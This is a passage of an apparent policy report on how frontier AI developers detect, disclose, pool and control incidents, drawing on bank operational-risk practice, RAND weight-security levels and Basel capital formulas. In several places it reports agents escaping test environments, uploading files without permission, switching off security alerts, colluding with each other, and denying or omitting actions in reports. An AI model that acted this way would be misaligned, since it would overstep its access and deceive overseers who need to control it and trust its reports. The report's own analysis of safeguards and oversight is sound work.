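The six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 include some of this kind. In one, an unreleased research model wrote instructions into its own notes to disregard its usual constraints, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, to have something to cite. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called OpenAI's disclosure framework a step in the right direction but noted that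 it is internal and voluntary. To show how common such behavior is, OpenAI would also have to publish the total number of cases and the number of runs in which it looked for them.

Even a full count of reported incidents would need careful interpretation, since a rise may only mean that staff have become more willing to report. Rewarding managers for low counts will also lower the count, even if just as many incidents occur.

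A blameless post-mortem is a review that reconstructs what happened and what people knew at each stage, without punishing honest mistakes. People who expect punishment tend to leave out the details that would explain the failure. The practice can let managers off lightly, particularly when the failure was a decision to carry on despite a warning. To address this, most versions don't protect recklessness or concealment, and a good review records who made each decision even if nobody loses their job.

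Developers have published useful post-mortems, including OpenAI's on GPT-4o and Anthropic's on its infrastructure bugs. But OpenAI doesn't commit to a retrospective after every incident. Its investigators determine the root cause of each one, and the company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". Staff could easily decide that a failure without victims doesn't need one. A wider review after OpenAI's July 5 repair might have covered what else the agents had been doing since May.

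### Monitors, outside hackers and employees

OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident through automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators, the press, or reviews of activity on and off its platform. It doesn't publish how many incidents it learns of through each channel. That breakdown would help show how well its monitoring works, because a company that hears about most of its failures from journalists has poor monitoring. Outsiders were the first to notice the problems in the GPT-4o, Grok and Hugging Face cases.

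Live monitoring can catch a failure within seconds, but only where developers have switched it on and the failure resembles one it was built to detect. OpenAI's problem in July was largely that it hadn't switched on its product guardrails for the test.

Bug bounties bring in people who don't share the staff's assumptions. OpenAI runs vulnerability disclosure programs alongside its own penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. These programs have produced real findings, as the Cathedral and Hacktron cases show. They are less useful for the failures that went unnoticed longest, because outsiders normally can't reach a developer's internal test environments. Krell also argues that a conventional security flaw has a patch, but there may be nothing specific to fix when an agent misuses access it should never have had.

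Whistleblower channels let employees who think managers are ignoring a problem report it without going through them. Ziosi and colleagues found that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all mention channels for reporting breaches of their frameworks, and that Microsoft also uses its channels for serious incidents. The general risk standards in their comparison don't explicitly cover such channels. The memo recommends legal or organizational protection for people who use them and a formal route for escalating serious cases. OpenAI's governance framework gives no figures for concerns raised or changes that followed, so an outsider can't tell whether employees trust the channel.

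### How long banks take to discover a loss

Banks have used these methods for decades and still find many failures late. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, studied more than 700,000 operational losses at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017. On average, staff became aware of an event 251 days after it happened, and the bank recorded the loss in its accounts 184 days after that.

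| Type of event | Days to discovery | Further days to recognition in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Improper business practices | 566 | 261 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 |
| Transactions and process management | 254 | 143 |
| Employee-related | 165 | 448 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 77 | 63 |
| Disasters | 60 | 132 |
| All events | 251 | 184 |

Internal fraud takes a long time to discover because the people responsible hide it. After adjusting for region, bank size and year, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that an external fraud still hidden at a given moment is about 40 percent more likely to be discovered than an internal one. Improper business practices, such as mis-selling, take even longer to discover, and legal proceedings then delay their recognition. Small banks discover problems more slowly than large ones, perhaps because they have fewer people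 working on risk. The average time to discovery is 146 days in North America and 403 in Western Europe. Stronger supervision is associated with faster discovery.

These averages include a loss only after a bank has found it and booked at least €20,000, so they leave out the worst cases, the failures that nobody ever discovered. They also leave out near misses.

The known delays at AI developers range from minutes to a few months. They are shorter than the banks' average of 251 days, but the comparison is biased in developers' favor because most of the serious agent incidents date from April 2026 or later. An incident from the start of April that took 251 days to find would surface only in December. It is also unclear which row of the table fits an AI agent. A broken server resembles a technology failure, which banks find in 77 days on average. An agent that leaves its spending out of a report,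 or denies having removed a monitor, behaves more like an internal fraudster, and developers should probably expect such cases to take longer to find.

### Pooling failures between companies

The data behind these results come from ORX, an association that banks set up in 2002 to share records of their operational losses. One bank may suffer a very large fraud only once in decades, but a large group of banks will have several to learn from. Members submit their losses every quarter under common reporting rules, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*. ORX checks the data's quality, then gives all participants access to each anonymized event. Each record in the version that Aldasoro and colleagues used contains the region, business line, type of event, amount and key dates, plus a rough indication of the bank's size. A bank can use the pool to see whether it loses more than its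 peers, or to test whether its hypothetical scenarios resemble what has happened elsewhere.

The pool took time to build and held 63,554 events from 36 institutions after five years, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*, an article on Risk.net. It now holds more than a million from over 80 banks. ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* (2026) describes how large losses can keep growing for years after a bank first reports them, so early figures also need revision.

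AI developers have a partial equivalent in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. In testimony to Congress, its executive director named six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). xAI is not on the list. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three categories of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass safeguards; threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards.

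The Forum's categories are more like the threat warnings that security teams exchange than a loss database. They have no clear place for a misconfigured test environment, a faulty release or an alert that staff dismissed. Members share information voluntarily, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that companies need clearer frameworks and protections before they will share it responsibly.

Anonymity would also be much harder to provide for AI developers than it is for banks. The banks' pool has more than 80 members, so a reader can't easily guess which one lost €2 million to a dishonest trader. Almost anyone in the industry could work out which of six developers had agents that took over an internal service, and that company's lawyers would be aware of this.

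A wider membership would make guessing harder. In August 2026, more than 120 technology organizations in an alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would confidentially report incidents and near misses, promptly notify affected organizations and review the causes together, and no single company would control the findings. In explaining the proposal, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, said there was "no broadly adopted community framework for confidentially sharing AI operational failures", Infosecurity Magazine reports. But more members would also mean more chances of a leak, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped is useful to attackers.

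On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small international pilot for sharing reports of AI incidents and near misses, modeled on aviation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Countries would first agree on common categories of incident, as the banks had to before they could compare their figures. Wong also wants information from governments and businesses that use the models, because most of what the public knows about the models' safety currently comes from the developers. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that participation could remain voluntary. ORX is also voluntary, but its members receive each other's data in return for their own, and a pilot would need to offer developers something comparable.

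## Which controls do developers run, and which are known to work?

Frontier AI developers publish long lists of controls but say much less about how well they work. The best evidence on individual controls comes largely from insurers and brokers, who study ordinary companies rather than AI developers. It supports some familiar security measures, such as fixing known flaws quickly, but doesn't cover most controls specific to frontier AI.

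### RAND's five security levels

Model weights get special attention because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should withstand and adds measures to those of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
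|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews, checks on vendors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, approval by several people, an insider threat program |
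| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, attempts by the developer to steal its own weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and software only from in-house teams or extremely reliable suppliers |

To build the levels, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each of five classes of attacker. RAND then placed each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the attack it counters, and adjusted the lists over several rounds of comments. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

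RAND's evidence is mostly about attacks, and it shows that hackers and spies have used the vast majority of the 38 attack methods somewhere. RAND did not test whether companies at SL3 lose fewer secrets than companies at SL2, and it describes its lists of security measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

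One of RAND's co-authors, Dan Lahav, also has a commercial interest in the subject. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies him as the company's chief executive, and Irregular is the contractor that ran the tests in the Meta and Google cases. A security contractor benefits when developers decide they need more security, though that doesn't make the levels wrong.

Developers don't publicly state which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. If so, most developers were only starting to defend against insiders. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into a standard for AI data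 centers.

The levels concern theft, but most serious incidents so far involved agents breaking out. A developer could meet SL4 for its weights and still run a hacking test with an open internet connection.

### Access, outgoing data and suppliers

The simplest way to protect weights is to let fewer people access them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access must fall to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface makes it easier to reduce access, because researchers can still run experiments on a model through software that returns results without exposing the weights. OpenAI says it limits interface access to authorized staff, reviews their permissions regularly and caps the rate of access.

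Two-person authorization blocks a sensitive action, such as exporting weights, until a second authorized person approves it. A thief with one stolen password then needs another, and a dishonest engineer needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. RAND includes approval by several people at SL3, and OpenAI lists it among its protections for unreleased weights. The control does little if the second person approves every request without reading it. Developers that give agents engineering work should also prevent agents from serving as the second approver, because OpenAI's supposedly separate agents readily cooperated in July.

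Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the weights are large, sometimes terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. If hardware capped outgoing data at 1 gigabyte a day, copying would take about five and a half years. The machine could still send out well over 100 million words of text a day, enough to serve many customers. A thief might get around the cap by compressing the file or using several machines at once. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

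Caps on outgoing data do little to protect trade secrets about how to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these secrets. It identifies 44 ways to obtain them and proposes five matching security levels. The FBI is reportedly investigating a hidden recording device at OpenAI, which a cap on outgoing data would not have stopped.

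An isolated test environment must contain the model as well as keep intruders out. The safest version has no route to the internet, so staff must copy in everything the test needs beforehand. That takes time, which gives engineers an incentive to leave a route open through a shared internal service. OpenAI's agents got out through such a service in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sandboxing during training and evaluations among the controls that can block harmful actions by a model.

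RAND's controls on suppliers range from reviewing a vendor's security, at SL2, to using almost no outside software, at SL5. Between those levels, RAND asks developers to keep an inventory of the software they use and to hold suppliers to the same security standard as themselves. A contractor that configures hacking tests should therefore meet the same requirements as the developer's own test team.

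Anthropic is replacing other firms' software with its own, partly written by Claude, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This would remove the kind of weakness that Cathedral used to enter Anthropic's business systems. But new software has new bugs, and fewer outsiders will have looked for them. RAND advises companies at SL1 to rely on established security products because homemade ones are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. Anthropic may have the resources to avoid that problem, but nobody has yet shown that it has done so.

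### What five developers promise

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the policies covered the security of model weights, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The table uses that paper for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and later documents for Anthropic and OpenAI.

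| Developer | Main documents | Security of weights | Holding back a release | Halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Covered in its risk reports | No unilateral promise since February 2026 | No unilateral promise since February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework; Preparedness Framework 2 | Encryption, approval by several people, monitoring | If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels | Safeguards required during development for "Critical" capabilities |
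| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Yes | Yes | If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | No |

xAI's policy looks the weakest of the five. It has no conditions for halting development, and it describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The others give themselves more to live up to, but they still decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with the conditions under which that reasoning would stop holding. This is a useful habit because it gives staff a specific reason to reopen the decision later.

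OpenAI's governance framework applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework does require security controls during development for models with "High" capabilities.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin similarly objects that Anthropic's legal compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments, in a list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic does run a review before it deploys a model internally, as its August risk report describes, but Calvin argues that it could stop doing so without breaking the framework.

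### Changing, releasing and withdrawing a model

Developers have several chances to stop a faulty release, one of which is to have a reviewer check each change before it goes live. Anthropic's risk report lists code review among its blocking controls. xAI had a review procedure in May 2025, but someone bypassed it. Developers can prevent this by having the software reject any change without a recorded approval. At SL3, RAND likewise recommends enforcing security policies through code instead of relying on staff to comply.

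A release gate is a set of conditions that a model must meet before customers can use it. OpenAI tests each model that falls under its governance framework, asks its Safety Advisory Group for recommendations and withholds the model if the remaining risk is too high. It treats some models as dangerous when it cannot rule out that they have crossed a threshold. This rightly requires evidence that a model is safe, but only for the risks that the framework lists. A 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users passed its tests because none of them measured flattery.

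In a staged release, a developer gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems and then widens access. If OpenAI had first sent the GPT-4o update to 1 percent of its 500 million weekly users, about 5 million people would have received the flattering version before the company decided whether to continue. The trial group also needs to be large enough for rare faults to appear. If a fault appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a developer needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance that it appears at least once.

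Staged release works only if someone recognizes the fault, so it is better at catching crashes and high error rates than harms that users enjoy at first. OpenAI had already tried the GPT-4o update on some users, who liked it, and a larger trial judged by the same measure would probably have gone just as well.

Rollback means returning to the previous version of a model. OpenAI began to withdraw the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, which limited the harm even though the earlier controls had failed. But rollback requires the developer to control every copy of the model, which is no longer possible once the weights are public or stolen. Rollback also can't undo an agent's actions, such as deleting a customer's database.

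Shutting a system down entirely requires someone to notice the problem and have the authority to act. In October, OpenAI's agents switched off alerts meant for the company's security team, so a shutdown that depended on those alerts might have come too late. A safer design would stop an agent automatically when its monitor stops reporting, though this would also interrupt harmless work whenever the monitor breaks.

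Restricted access limits who can use a model or what they can do with it. It reduces the number of people who could misuse the model and the number of users the developer has to watch. Delaying a release has a similar but temporary effect. According to thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the delay of the company's Mythos model among its costly safety decisions. Calvin's criticisms suggest caution about such lists, because a company can point to its good decisions while remaining free to decide differently next time.

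### Pauses as a control

A pause stops a risky activity while the developer repairs the process around it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". Pausing has the advantage that staff can do it before they understand the fault, but they need to understand it before they restart. In July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after fixing one flaw, while its agents were still looking for other ways out.

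OpenAI's September pause, which followed an agent's escape during a training run, was much broader and covered its most advanced models. Even five days, the length California alleges, could have been enough if the problem was small and the company fixed it. To judge the pause, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI required before restarting and who confirmed that the company had met those requirements.

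In its latest pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the next generation required a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend) than the company had at the time. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

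Anthropic will extend the six-week delay of its latest frontier model if it is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This is better than a fixed date, but Anthropic still decides whether the progress is satisfactory. A measurable condition, such as an outside team failing to steal the weights in a month of trying, would be harder to relax under pressure.

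Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's own pace supports him. METR estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that rate applied to all of Anthropic's work, a six-week delay would lose as much progress as a 12-week delay a year ago. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but the rise makes it harder for other companies to claim that investors would punish any delay.

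According to Mathur, Anthropic says it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. Before adopting a major new training technique, the company also assesses whether the technique would make a model less safe or harder to monitor, which extends change review to research. OpenAI's main public change in Mathur's account is its September framework for disclosing failures to outsiders, which does not itself prevent failures.

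### The pledge Anthropic removed

Anthropic used to promise such pauses in advance. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

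Anthropic replaced that approach on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, fix shortcomings and increase transparency and accountability. The new policy includes a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside reviews. Calvin describes the change more harshly, saying the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were low enough. Later revisions kept the new structure, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

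The case against a unilateral pledge is that a careful company could stop while a less careful one went ahead. Amodei made a version of this argument in November, when he wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The argument is strongest against a long pause by one company and weaker against a six-week delay, which Anthropic evidently considers acceptable.

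The case for a pledge is that managers decide when to stop before they are under pressure to continue. Without one, they must make that decision at a time when stopping would hurt the company most. Anthropic's November delay shows that a company can pause without a pledge, but not that Anthropic would do so if it were behind or if a rival were about to release a better model.

Parts of the new policy do have practical effects. The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary in Swedish. In its roadmap, Anthropic had also promised to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. Anthropic's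 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal on October 6, 2026. A goal with a date and a test is easier to check than a promise to keep risks acceptable, although Anthropic both set this goal and ran the comparison.

Some critics think better controls won't be enough, with or without a pledge. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts Amodei's view that good operations and moderate caution can make AI's risks acceptable, though he concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The concession is plausible for deployed products, but most of the data on whether individual safeguards reduce harm come from ordinary corporate security.

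### What insurers have found

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies that compared security controls with incidents or losses at real organizations. Eleven came from industry and seven from academia. The studies' designs differed too much to combine their results into one estimate, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that ranked near the top in several studies.

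Two controls stood out, reducing the attack surface and installing security fixes quickly. The attack surface is all the points where an outsider could try to get in. Companies reduce it by "hardening" their systems, for example by closing network connections they don't need.

Several of the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Marsh, an insurance broker, compared companies' questionnaire answers with their insurance claims. Coalition and At-Bay, which sell cyber insurance, analyzed claims. Microsoft and Google studied attacks on accounts with their own services. The survey by Gandal and colleagues, in the last row of the table, relied on organizations to report the attacks they had suffered.

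| Control | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Companies without it were 5.58 times as likely to file a claim | Marsh |
| Management of privileged access | 2.92 times | Marsh |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 times | Marsh |
| Security training | 1.76 times | Marsh |
| Email filtering | 1.56 times | Marsh |
| Multifactor authentication, across a company | 1.44 times | Marsh |
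| Multifactor authentication, on one account | 99 percent lower risk of compromise | Microsoft |
| Device-based authentication, on one account | Stopped 94 percent of phishing-based attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones | Google |
| Replacing software its maker no longer supports | Companies still using it were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim | Coalition |
| Fixing critical flaws | Companies with one unfixed flaw were 33 percent more likely to file a claim | Coalition |
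| Moving email to the cloud | Claims at 0.19 percent of firms with Microsoft's own-server system, 0.14 percent with its cloud service and 0.07 percent with Google's | At-Bay |
| Six basic controls together | 42 percent of organizations attacked, against 80 percent without them | Survey |

The measured benefit of multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, depends heavily on the setting. Microsoft found that it cut the risk to an account by 99 percent. In Marsh's data, companies using it were only about 31 percent less likely to file a claim (a ratio of 1.44). One explanation is that companies apply it unevenly. If a company with 1,000 accounts protects 990 of them, an attacker can still try the other ten. Marsh's sample may also include companies that face more skilled attackers.

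None of the 18 studies was a randomized trial, and few had a design that could show cause and effect. A company that hardens its systems probably also has better engineers and a more attentive board. Marsh tested its controls one at a time, so it couldn't separate these influences. The same well-run companies probably account for much of the results for both hardening and privileged access, so multiplying the two ratios to get a 16-fold reduction in risk would probably overstate the benefit. Size can also matter far more than other factors. In one study of web hosting providers, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent.

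Commercial interests could affect what the companies study and publish. Microsoft is unlikely to publish a study showing that its authentication doesn't work. BitSight, which sells security ratings, found that its own main score was the best predictor of ransomware incidents. Insurers have more reason to get the answer right because they pay for their customers' losses, but they also use such studies as marketing. Woods and Seymour, who wrote the review, were both affiliated with the insurer Coalition, whose claims report is one of their sources, although the article declares no conflict of interest.

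The main findings are still fairly credible because they recur across different datasets, make technical sense, and favor routine maintenance, which is hard to sell, over security products. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company runs a control matters more than whether it has one, and they doubt that requiring specific controls would reduce risk. This makes it hard to compare developers by their published frameworks, which mostly list the controls that exist.

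### How far the evidence reaches

The finding about attack surface applies best to AI developers. RAND makes reducing attack surface the main theme of SL3, and Anthropic's restricted clusters and OpenAI's limited interfaces are meant to do this. But Marsh asked companies only whether they used "hardening techniques", so a developer can't use its ratio of 5.58 to estimate how much a restricted cluster would help. Insurance claims also mostly reflect crimes that cost the victim money, so a foreign intelligence service could quietly copy a model's weights and might never cause a claim.

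Fixing software flaws quickly probably matters more now than when insurers collected their data. AI models find flaws faster, and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. For this reason, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The shorter deadline applies to flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, and Google's equivalent team will reach the same limit a year later.

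Anthropic's count of 18,000 fixed issues is harder to interpret. Woods and Seymour cite research finding that attackers ever exploit only about 5 percent of vulnerabilities. If the same share applied here, attackers would have exploited about 900 of Anthropic's issues. But that research covers flaws in published software, and AI may raise the share by making attacks easier. The number of serious flaws still open, and how long they have been open, would be a better measure of the company's security than the number it has fixed.

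Most controls specific to frontier developers have no published evidence on outcomes. Woods and Seymour report no results for two-person authorization or limits on outgoing data, and nobody appears to have measured whether either reduces thefts of model weights. The same is true of restricted training clusters and isolated environments for agent tests. No one seems to have compared harm with and without release gates, staged model releases, or pauses in training. Incidents have shown how some of these controls fail, which helps developers fix them, but incidents can't show how often the controls succeed.

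Weight theft may be too rare, or too well hidden, for incident statistics to show which controls work. In 2024, RAND knew of one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. Developers can get evidence faster by attacking their own systems. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) requires both automated and manual attempts to steal the weights, and a developer could publish how many attempts it made, how many succeeded and how long its staff took to notice. Similar trials could measure how often an agent escapes a test environment. These trials would not prove that a control can stop a foreign intelligence service, but a control that fails against the developer's own testers is unlikely to do better against such a service.

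## How would a capital requirement work at an AI developer?

A capital requirement would let a frontier developer choose its own controls but require it to hold capital against the risk that remains. This is attractive while little is known about which controls work, because the regulator wouldn't have to choose them. Most of the difficulties arise because the regulator would have to measure the remaining risk.

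### Paying for risk in advance

A bank gets most of its money from depositors and other lenders, and a smaller part from its shareholders. The shareholders' part is the bank's capital, and it shrinks first when the bank loses money. A capital requirement sets a minimum for this capital that rises with the bank's risk. The bank can still lend this money out, so long as shareholders are the ones who stand to lose it.

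Shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders do, so capital costs a bank more than debt. Suppose shareholders want 12 percent a year and lenders want 6 percent. Replacing €1 billion of debt with capital then costs the bank €60 million a year. (Economists dispute how large this cost is, since a bank with more capital is also a safer investment.) If better controls reduced the requirement by €1 billion, the bank would start saving €60 million a year before any accident happened. Without the requirement, the bank loses no money from weak controls until something goes wrong, and the managers responsible may have left by then.

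A young AI developer that has raised most of its money from shareholders could meet a bank-style capital requirement without changing anything. Much of its capital would also be tied up in chips, data centers and the value of its models, which could be hard to sell after a disaster that frightened its customers. A rule for developers would therefore probably have to require assets that are safe and easy to sell, such as government bonds. This would be a heavy burden for developers, because they couldn't spend the money held in bonds on computing power.

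### The three Basel II methods

Basel II let banks calculate their operational risk charge in three ways. The simplest, set out in the Basel Committee's *Basic indicator approach*, was 15 percent of average gross income over the previous three years, leaving out any year in which it was negative. Gross income is measured before operating expenses, so a developer couldn't lower the charge by spending heavily on salaries and computing. A developer with gross income of €20 billion a year would need €3 billion of capital. The charge didn't depend on how well a bank was run, so a bank that halved its losses by fixing its controls needed as much capital as before.

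The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* divided a bank into eight business lines and set the capital requirement for each as a percentage of its gross income. The percentage was 12 for retail banking, retail brokerage and asset management, 15 for commercial banking and agency services, and 18 for corporate finance, trading and payments. Each percentage reflected the typical relationship between losses and income in that line across the industry. To use this method, a bank had to satisfy its supervisor that its board actively oversaw operational risk, its risk management system was sound, and it had enough resources for the work. An AI version might apply a higher percentage to income from agents that act on customers' computers than to income from a chatbot that only answers questions, but nobody has the industry-wide loss figures needed to set the percentages.

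Under the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a bank could use its own statistical model if its supervisor approved. The model had to estimate an amount that would cover a year's operational losses with 99.9 percent probability. It had to draw on the bank's own losses, losses at other firms, expert scenarios, and factors such as the quality of the bank's controls. The Committee asked for at least five years of internal loss data, or three when a bank first adopted the method.

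A firm can learn very little about a one-in-1,000-year loss from five years of data. It would need about 3,000 years without a particular kind of disaster to be 95 percent confident that the yearly probability was below 1 in 1,000. If six developers pooled their records, they would still need about 500 years each, and their technology would have to stay the same throughout. The Committee warned that estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable where a bank had seen few losses and rare ones could be enormous, and it allowed scenarios to carry more weight in such cases. Every frontier developer is in that position, so its capital would depend largely on its own experts' guesses about disasters, and each pessimistic guess would cost the company money.

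### The Basel III formula

The Committee's December 2017 reforms removed the internal models and replaced all three methods with a single formula, in force in the Basel rules since January 2023. It combines the size of a bank with its record of losses:

Capital = BIC × ILM

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

The business indicator component (BIC) measures a bank's size. The bank calculates it from the business indicator, a figure built from its income and averaged over three years. It multiplies the first €1 billion of the indicator by 12 percent, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15 percent, and anything above that by 18 percent, then adds the results. In the Basel Committee's example, an indicator of €35 billion gives a BIC of 0.12 + 4.35 + 0.90 = €5.37 billion.

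ILM is the internal loss multiplier, which raises or lowers the charge according to the bank's loss record. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years. The multiple presumably allows for rare years that are much worse than average. OSFI's *Capital Adequacy Requirements (CAR)* (2023), the Canadian bank supervisor's version of the rules, gives the same formula for the multiplier, with size brackets in Canadian dollars.

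When LC equals BIC, the expression in brackets is e − 1 + 1 = e, and its natural logarithm is 1, so the bank holds exactly its BIC. It holds more if its losses are larger and less if they are smaller. The exponent and the logarithm both dampen the effect of very large losses. A bank with no losses still has a multiplier of ln(e − 1), about 0.54, so a perfect record cuts the charge by at most 46 percent. This limit seems sensible because a clean record may be luck.

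### A developer with a €20 billion business indicator

A hypothetical developer with a business indicator of €20 billion would have a BIC of 1 × 0.12 + 19 × 0.15 = €2.97 billion. The table shows how its capital requirement changes with its recorded losses. Most of a real developer's indicator would probably come from the "services" part of the calculation, which counts fee income without deducting staff or technology costs.

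| Average recorded losses per year | Loss component | Multiplier | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0.54 | €1.61 billion |
| €100 million | €1.5 billion | 0.83 | €2.47 billion |
| €198 million | €2.97 billion | 1.00 | €2.97 billion |
| €400 million | €6 billion | 1.25 | €3.70 billion |
| €1 billion | €15 billion | 1.68 | €4.99 billion |

Now suppose the developer has no earlier losses and suffers a single loss of €1 billion. Its average annual loss over ten years rises to €100 million, and its capital requirement rises by about €860 million. At the 6 percent cost used earlier, the additional capital costs about €52 million a year, or roughly €520 million over the ten years that the loss stays in the average. In total, the accident costs the developer about one and a half times the original loss. The added cost is a real incentive to avoid such an accident, though the €1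 billion loss was already a larger one.

The ten-year average also makes the capital requirement slow to fall when a developer improves. Even if the developer fixes the cause of the accident within a week, the loss still counts for ten years. A bank can ask its supervisor to exclude losses that are no longer relevant to its risk, but the Committee expects this to be rare and suggests keeping each loss in the record for at least about three years first. AI developers would often ask for exclusions, because they retire models quickly and could argue that each accident involved an old one. The supervisor would then have to judge whether the model or the process around it had caused the loss.

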